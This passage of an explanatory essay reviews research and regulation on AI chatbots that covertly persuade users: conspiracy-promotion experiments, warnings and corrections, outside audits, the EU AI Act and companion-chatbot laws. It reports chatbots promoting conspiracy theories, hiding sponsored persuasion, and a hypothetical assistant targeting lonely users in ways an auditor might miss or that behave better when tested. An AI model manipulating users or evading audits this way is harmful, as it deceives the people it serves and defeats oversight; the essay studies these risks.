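|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

OpenAI's safeguards made little difference to GPT-4o, which still tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97 per cent of conversations. Instructing the chatbot to be accurate reduced the rise in belief by about two-thirds and left it almost as good at arguing against conspiracy theories. In about 15 per cent of conversations with this instruction, the chatbot did not promote the theory and often argued against it instead. A newer model, GPT-5.2, usually did the same without being told to be accurate. When the researchers asked it to promote a theory, belief in that theory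 fell by 14 points.

An accuracy rule therefore protects people better than most of the warnings did, and it works without them having to do anything. But the chatbot can still mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, the chatbot's arguments for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. The rule also has to be imposed by whoever controls the chatbot, and a company that profits from misleading its users has little reason to do so.

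The researchers also tested whether people could recover. In the first experiment, they told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, one participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent after the first conversation, then fell to 10 per cent after the correction.

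This is good evidence that a false belief is easy to reverse soon after a chatbot has planted it, though the correction came immediately and the researchers had a record of every false claim. In ordinary life, someone would first have to suspect something was wrong, but people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory came away trusting AI more than before. Nobody knows whether a correction would work as well on a belief that a program had reinforced for a year.

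### What an outside audit could find

Outside checks could help even users who suspect nothing. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could regularly send it the same questions and watch for changes in its answers. They would need a baseline, such as an earlier version or the same model without the company's instructions.

Suppose an auditor poses as 1,000 users who want help with a budget. The reference version advises 400 of them to keep their subscription, and the company's version advises 460 to do so. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. But suppose the company's version treats 98 per cent of users as the reference version does and tells all of the loneliest 2 per cent to keep their subscription. The total would rise from 400 to about 412, which could easily be chance. The auditor could catch this by inventing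 many lonely users, but she would have to think of testing for loneliness.

A tester would struggle to imitate someone who has confided in the assistant for a year, and the assistant might behave better if it recognised the test. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing is difficult without access to a system's aims and records. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), which audits chatbots for persuasion in everyday conversations, describes earlier work of this kind as practically non-existent.

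An auditor of a platform that distributes likes, discounts or notifications would check whether these rewards are more common when a user is about to leave than at other moments. If they are, the platform may be timing them to keep people there. Measurements like those from the two-option game could also help. But the auditor would need the company's records, and an odd pattern may have an innocent cause, such as friends writing to people who have gone quiet.

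### The European ban

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits two kinds of manipulation. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. The other covers systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans can apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or its effect, but only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

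This last requirement would probably exclude the subscription assistant, since a few unwanted monthly payments are a small loss for most people. But the Act's preamble includes harm that accumulates over time, so years of costly dependence might qualify. It is also debatable whether "purposefully" covers a system that learned manipulative techniques from users' ratings without anyone intending it to.

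The bans took effect in February 2025, but according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that violations can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

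The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act for systems whose provider also made the underlying model and for systems built into very large platforms (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). National authorities handle most others. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). McNeil (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, that the AI Office was due to gain 38 staff.

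The Act's first enforcement test concerned incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). So there is little evidence yet on whether the bans deter anyone from manipulating users.

### Company policies and companion chatbots

AI companies have treated manipulation differently in their safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it would address it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It set a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Anthropic tests whether its models could run influence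 campaigns, but the result described earlier was inconclusive.

In Europe, the AI Act now limits this discretion by requiring providers of the most advanced models to address harmful manipulation as a risk of large-scale harm. But such rules are designed for unusually capable models and severe harm, so they might not cover an ordinary assistant that makes lonely customers feel guilty.

Some newer laws specifically cover companion chatbots. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be children that the companion is not human and that they should take a break. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that provision. New York's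 law, in force since November 2025, also requires a suicide procedure and regular reminders that the companion is a machine.

The reminders to take a break might interrupt a habit, but those saying that the companion is a machine seem less promising, since people who fall in love with a chatbot usually know what it is. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 dealt with manipulation more directly. They would bar companies from designing companions to make people dependent and from preventing users from leaving, which would cover some of the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues studied.

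### Protection against a patient system

These protections are arguably enough. A few sentences of warning can halve a chatbot's effect, and a prompt correction can reverse it. In the eight-week experiment, people sensed even mild covert persuasion and became less willing to keep using the service. In the conspiracy experiments, frequent AI users were harder to persuade than others, so experience may help. Protection also doesn't have to eliminate the effect, because some people who still change their minds after a warning may have heard a good argument.

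Repetition weakens this case. In the earlier example of nightly offers to renew, the assistant raised its user's chance of accepting on a given evening from 5 to 11 per cent. Suppose a warning halves that increase, so the chance is 8 per cent. Over 30 evenings, the chance that she accepts at least once falls only from about 97 to 92 per cent. It would be 79 per cent if the assistant made the same offers without added influence. The danger is smaller for someone whose mind is made up, but halving the effect of each attempt is poor protection even for her if the attempts never stop. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also expect that disclosures may become less effective as people get used to them.

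A system that talks to people repeatedly can also use subtler persuasion. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbot to hide that it was promoting books, the share of people choosing a sponsored one fell from 61 to 41 per cent, still nearly twice the share with ordinary search. Only about 15 per cent of the people who used this version reported noticing any bias. A company with one chance to make a sale might prefer the pushier version, but one that talks to its customers every day could accept the smaller effect to keep their trust.

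Reducing the number of chances such a system gets to influence people may help more than making them warier each time. The user could cancel her subscription the day she decides to, instead of waiting until the end of the month. A law could help people who put this off by requiring subscriptions to lapse unless customers confirm them. The assistant could still try to persuade her to confirm, but if she did nothing, she would stop paying.
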